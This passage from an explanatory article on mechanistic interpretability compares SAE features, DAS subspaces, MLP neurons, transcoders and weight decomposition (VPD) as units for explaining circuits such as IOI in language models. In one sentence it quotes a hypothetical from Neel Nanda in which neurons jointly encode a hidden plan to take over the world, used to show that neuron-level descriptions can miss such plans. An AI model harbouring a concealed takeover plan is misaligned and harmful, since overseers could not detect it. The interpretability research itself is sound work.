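| Swap the group's strengths between sentences, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged | A group chosen in the same way from shuffled labels, and features from an SAE with random directions | The controls switch about as many answers |
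| Patch the subspace except for the part that the group contributes | The full subspace patch | The answer still switches, so the features leave out much of the signal |
| Repeat the search in an SAE trained from another seed | Features chosen from shuffled labels in the second SAE | No similar group appears, if the claim is that the features belong to the model |

The first test is stricter than ordinary labelling because, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes, a description can predict one feature's activity and also fit unrelated features. The survey therefore recommends testing the description on contrasting examples that were not used to write it, and checking that it distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. It also warns that an intervention can succeed without reproducing the unmodified model's computation. An experimenter should therefore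 check that the swapped features change the Name Movers' attention, as the subspace does.

The third test is easy to overlook, but it is needed because a group of features might switch half of the answers and still leave a second, equally effective signal in the reconstruction error or in other features. It could then be correct to say that the group carries some position information, but not that it encodes all of it. How much the features may leave out depends on which claim the researcher wants to make.

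Published IOI experiments cover parts of the table. Makelov and colleagues were able to control the model using gated and TopK SAEs, which is good evidence that SAE features can carry the task's variables, though those SAEs were trained on IOI sentences. The standard SAEs trained on web text would probably fail the second test, because they gave about as much control as SAEs with random decoder directions.

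*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, which connected the position signal to "and", gives a clearer account of what some features represent. But its three layer 5 features are active at the second "John", before the S-Inhibition Heads move the information to the last token, so they belong to an earlier stage of the computation than the subspace after layer 8.

The evidence for interpretable features and the evidence for the DAS direction come from different places in the model. To finish promoting the claim, a researcher would train an SAE on the residual stream after layer 8 and find a group of features that passes the tests at the last token. Until then, it is reasonable to say that SAE features carry position information in the IOI circuit, but not that a known set of features accounts for this subspace.

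### Why the reverse direction needs new tests

A researcher might instead start with SAE features and look for a subspace. The obvious candidate is the span of their decoder directions, but patching that subspace can change more than swapping the features' strengths does. Suppose the example above had a third feature, with direction (0, 1), that represents which name occurs twice. Swapping only the two position features' strengths leaves the third feature unchanged. But the position features' directions span the whole plane, which includes the third feature's direction, so patching the plane would change both the position and the name.

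The subspace would have failed its test even though the features passed theirs. To repair the claim, the researcher could use DAS to look for a smaller subspace inside the plane, then check on new sentences that it changes the position but not the name. Features can also fall short where a subspace passes. The SAEs had few features for the repeated name in head 10.0's queries, although it affected the answer.

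*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* suggests finding the heads that use a subspace by checking which subspaces each head's query, key and value weights read from, and which subspace the head writes to. Linking these subspaces across layers would give a circuit of subspaces. The weights identify only candidate heads, so a researcher still has to patch each candidate's contribution along the subspace and compare the effect with that of patching other heads of similar overall importance.

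In IOI, whether a claim about a head passes depends on how it is worded. The S-Inhibition Heads write along a direction in the residual stream that carries the position signal, but Wu and colleagues could not find the whole signal in any single head of layer 8. That result would block the claim that head 8.6 or 8.10 carries the signal alone, but not the claim that each contributes to it. A claim that one of these heads performs a reusable operation would need a further test, such as Quirke's transfer between prompts.

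Researchers have also successfully gone directly from features to a head, finding that induction head 5.1 prefers longer matches. This result is convincing because the follow-up tests examined the head itself and could have failed even if the feature labels were right.

Testing heads one at a time can still mislead when several can do the same job. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which silencing a planning region on one side of the brain disturbed activity there, but the activity quickly recovered. When the researchers silenced both sides, it did not recover during the planning period. Only the two results together showed that either side could help restore the other. A researcher tracing a subspace back to its heads should likewise intervene on the candidate heads separately and together, and check whether other heads take over.

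## Do neurons or weight components make a better unit?

A claim about SAE features needs many tests, partly because the features come from a second network and may be products of its training. Two recent proposals are meant to stay closer to the model itself. One returns to the neurons in the MLP blocks, which exist without any extra training. The other splits up the model's weights instead of its activations.

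Neurons have turned out to be better units than most researchers thought, and in later layers many learned features are close copies of neurons. But neurons exist only inside MLP blocks, so they can't replace attention heads or directions in the residual stream. Weight components can also describe attention, but they have to be learned, and the results below come from a model smaller than GPT-2 Small.

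### The cat and car neuron

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition and turned from neurons to SAEs.

Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was a mistake. He helped publish the early evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, an AI company. He thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version.

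He suggests instead that a neuron's functions usually develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its functions were unrelated.

### What the percentages count

In many current language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and uses the result to scale a fixed vector:

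$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a\,w$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are weighted sums of the stream's numbers, $w$ is the fixed vector, and SiLU is a smooth function. SiLU($g$) is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. The activation $a$ can have either sign. When $a$ is 3 the neuron adds $3w$, and when $a$ is −2 it adds $-2w$. These can favour quite different words, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as the neuron's two "poles".

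| Work | Model | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons | One main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The GPT-2 XL figures come from the Hindustan Times (2026). In Qwen3-32B, about another 7 per cent of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He calls these audits preliminary.

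The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, points out. The 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, scored automatic descriptions of neurons much as researchers now score the labels of SAE features. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail if its description was poor. Even the two GPT-2 XL figures therefore come from different tools and criteria. Sampling error matters much less, since a result of 70 per cent from 500 neurons has a margin of error of only about four points.

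The Qwen figure also counts a different unit. If 90 per cent of poles had one job, and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one job at each pole. The result also depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes. One neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that in small samples limited to strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures.

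According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda considers this definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Almost any two things have something in common, so a broad label is of little use unless it can be used to predict what else will activate the neuron. The label for the InceptionV1 neuron can be used this way. For example, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

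### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neuron descriptions more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A judge model that saw the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron.

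A harder test was to ablate the neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a ten-billion-token collection. Most neurons had either one computational function or one that mattered far more than the rest. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

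Another approach examines what a neuron adds to the stream instead of what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John". They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

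In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can be used to steer models about as well as trained methods. But neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with SAE features.

### How many neurons would a complete account need?

Nanda also objects that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. His example, reported by the Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active alongside a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. An accurate description of the neuron alone would not reveal the plan. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings,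 according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

Tigges and colleagues' partial answer is that most neurons hardly matter on any given token. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. When they kept only the 7.8 per cent of neurons with the strongest activations within the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

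In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models. Tigges and colleagues studied a model in which one expert processes every token, and they left that expert intact. Counting it, they kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons.

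These results mean that a complete account of even one token would be extremely long and would cover only that token, though they don't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one reason to study models' internals was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work in those situations.

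### Circuits built from neurons

Explaining a single behaviour takes far fewer neurons. But the agreement circuits described earlier seemed to need many more neurons than SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons should have used the activations inside an MLP block as neurons. The comparisons instead used the coordinates of the block's output, which have no special meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of inner activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

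Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. Their method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. At an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so it credits the input with 1.76, the full output. Multiplying the input by SiLU's slope at 2 would give 2.18, which is more than the output.

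With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. Neurons therefore matched SAE features without an extra network or reconstruction error. The connections between neurons were much less compact, with about 100,000 needed for 80 per cent faithfulness. The sentences follow fixed templates, which probably helps a small set of neurons suffice. Li and Subramani found that the important neurons varied greatly between examples of the same task.

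The neurons can also reveal intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength altered the top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

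The 23 neurons are a hand-picked subset, so they don't show that the other 234 are as easy to understand. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so a neuron circuit made this way leaves out why a head attended where it did, as do the attribution graphs in an earlier section.

### When a learned feature is a neuron

If neurons and transcoder features both give good circuits, they may be partly the same units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity with those of a single neuron above a threshold such as 0.7. Neuron features were a small share of the features in most transcoders but accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers. They were much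 rarer in early layers.

They were also more likely to survive a change of seed. The table shows results for transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features in the dictionary | Also found with another seed | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most of the features a transcoder reliably learns are neurons. This fits the smaller dictionaries better than the largest, where slightly more than half of the stable features are not neuron features. The number of stable non-neuron features rose from 2,200 to 11,500 as the dictionaries widened, but in the largest dictionary they make up only about 3 per cent of feature activity.

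A second test compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while the other features scored about 0.05. The other features therefore contribute little to the match. But 0.3 is low, so even the whole transcoder is a rough substitute for the block.

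Transcoders still find some concepts that single neurons don't isolate. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active in one layer. Transcoder features combine two to four neurons, and some respond only to "red". Transcoders also isolate particular word pairs much better than neurons do. For 75.6 per cent of 1,500 word pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair. For neurons, almost none did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents all these concepts separately.

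Research on arithmetic shows why a list of neurons can be an incomplete explanation even when every neuron on it matters. Other researchers traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer that together write to a low-dimensional subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching transcoder features, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. All three descriptions of this computation are useful, and the subspace shows what the neurons jointly pass on.

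So neurons are a serious alternative to transcoder features in MLP blocks, especially in later layers. They don't replace the three views, because a list of neurons would leave out the heads in the IOI circuit and the position signal those heads exchange.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition applies to attention and MLP blocks alike. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a remainder $\Delta$ that training keeps small:

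$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Suppose a matrix turns $(x, y)$ into $(2x, 3y)$. One piece can double $x$ and another can triple $y$. On the input $(1, 0)$, the second piece writes zero, so removing it does not change the output.

There are many ways to split a matrix into such pieces. The method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for one in which the model needs few pieces on any particular input:

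1. A separate network predicts how important each piece is for the current token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a value $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. The model runs with the altered weights, and the training loss rises if its predictions differ from the original model's.
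4. Further penalties push the importance values down and discourage pieces that are needed on many inputs.

Some values of $m_c$ are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible. This detects pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing either one does. An ordinary test that ablates everything outside a circuit at once would treat both as unnecessary, but VPD has to count both as important because the optimiser can remove one without the other.

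Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available pieces, the decomposition used 9,972, and an average token needed 205 of them. They measured how well the pieces reproduced the model by its prediction loss, and by how much of its original training it would have taken to reach the same loss:

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
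|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |

The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the supposedly unimportant ones still have some effect on its output. An optimiser can also find harmful combinations of them. After 20 search steps, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps by 25.3. These results make it hard to treat the list of important pieces as complete, although Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack.

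VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders for a given number of active units. However, VPD is trained directly to match the model's output, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each layer. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance held up better when it was tested on a different objective.

VPD's clearer advantage is that it doesn't split pieces as the dictionary grows. Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed about the same. An SAE can split a broad feature into narrow ones. If VPD did the same with its pieces, training would sometimes switch on the ones it had marked as unimportant, which would spoil the output.

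### One piece across several heads

In attention layers, a piece can span several heads. Leaving out the model's adjustment for distance, the attention score in head $h$ is a sum over pairs of one query piece $c$ and one key piece $c'$:

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} \left(v_c^\top x_i\right)\left(u_c^{h\top} u_{c'}^{h}\right)\left(v_{c'}^\top x_j\right)$$

The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens match what the pieces read. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so the same pair of pieces can direct attention strongly in one head and weakly in another.

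One head in the model's second layer puts on average about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so on the object view it would be called a Previous Token Head. VPD attributes this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, each of which has substantial weight in several heads. Removing the interaction between these pieces also removed attention to recent tokens from the other heads that had it. The label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in other heads. These heads aren't duplicates, because they mostly read different information from the tokens they attend to.

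The same query piece, paired with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, directs attention to the boundaries between phrases. In a third, more localised behaviour, a query piece for verbs such as "is" interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there", mostly in one head and slightly in another. Whether the head is a good unit therefore depends on the behaviour.

### Relating the pieces to the other views

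Weight components may also help to explain why neurons work as well as they do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. Part of her evidence is that VPD found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. Braun and colleagues' model has 12,288 MLP neurons but only 9,972 components in total, including those for attention. This is suggestive, but VPD may have missed some components, since the important ones don't fully reproduce the model.

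Parameter decomposition adds a fourth kind of unit to reconcile with heads, subspaces and SAE features. Its pieces can be related to the other units fairly directly, because each piece has a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a measurable share in each head. For instance, a researcher could connect them to the IOI findings by decomposing GPT-2 Small and checking which pieces in layers 7 and 8 write along the direction that DAS found. But the pieces are learned, so they need the same kinds of controls as SAE features.

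Both proposals took their current form at Goodfire, but its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a network. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that they will use learned subspaces for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention. He considers MLP blocks already fairly sparse and tractable.
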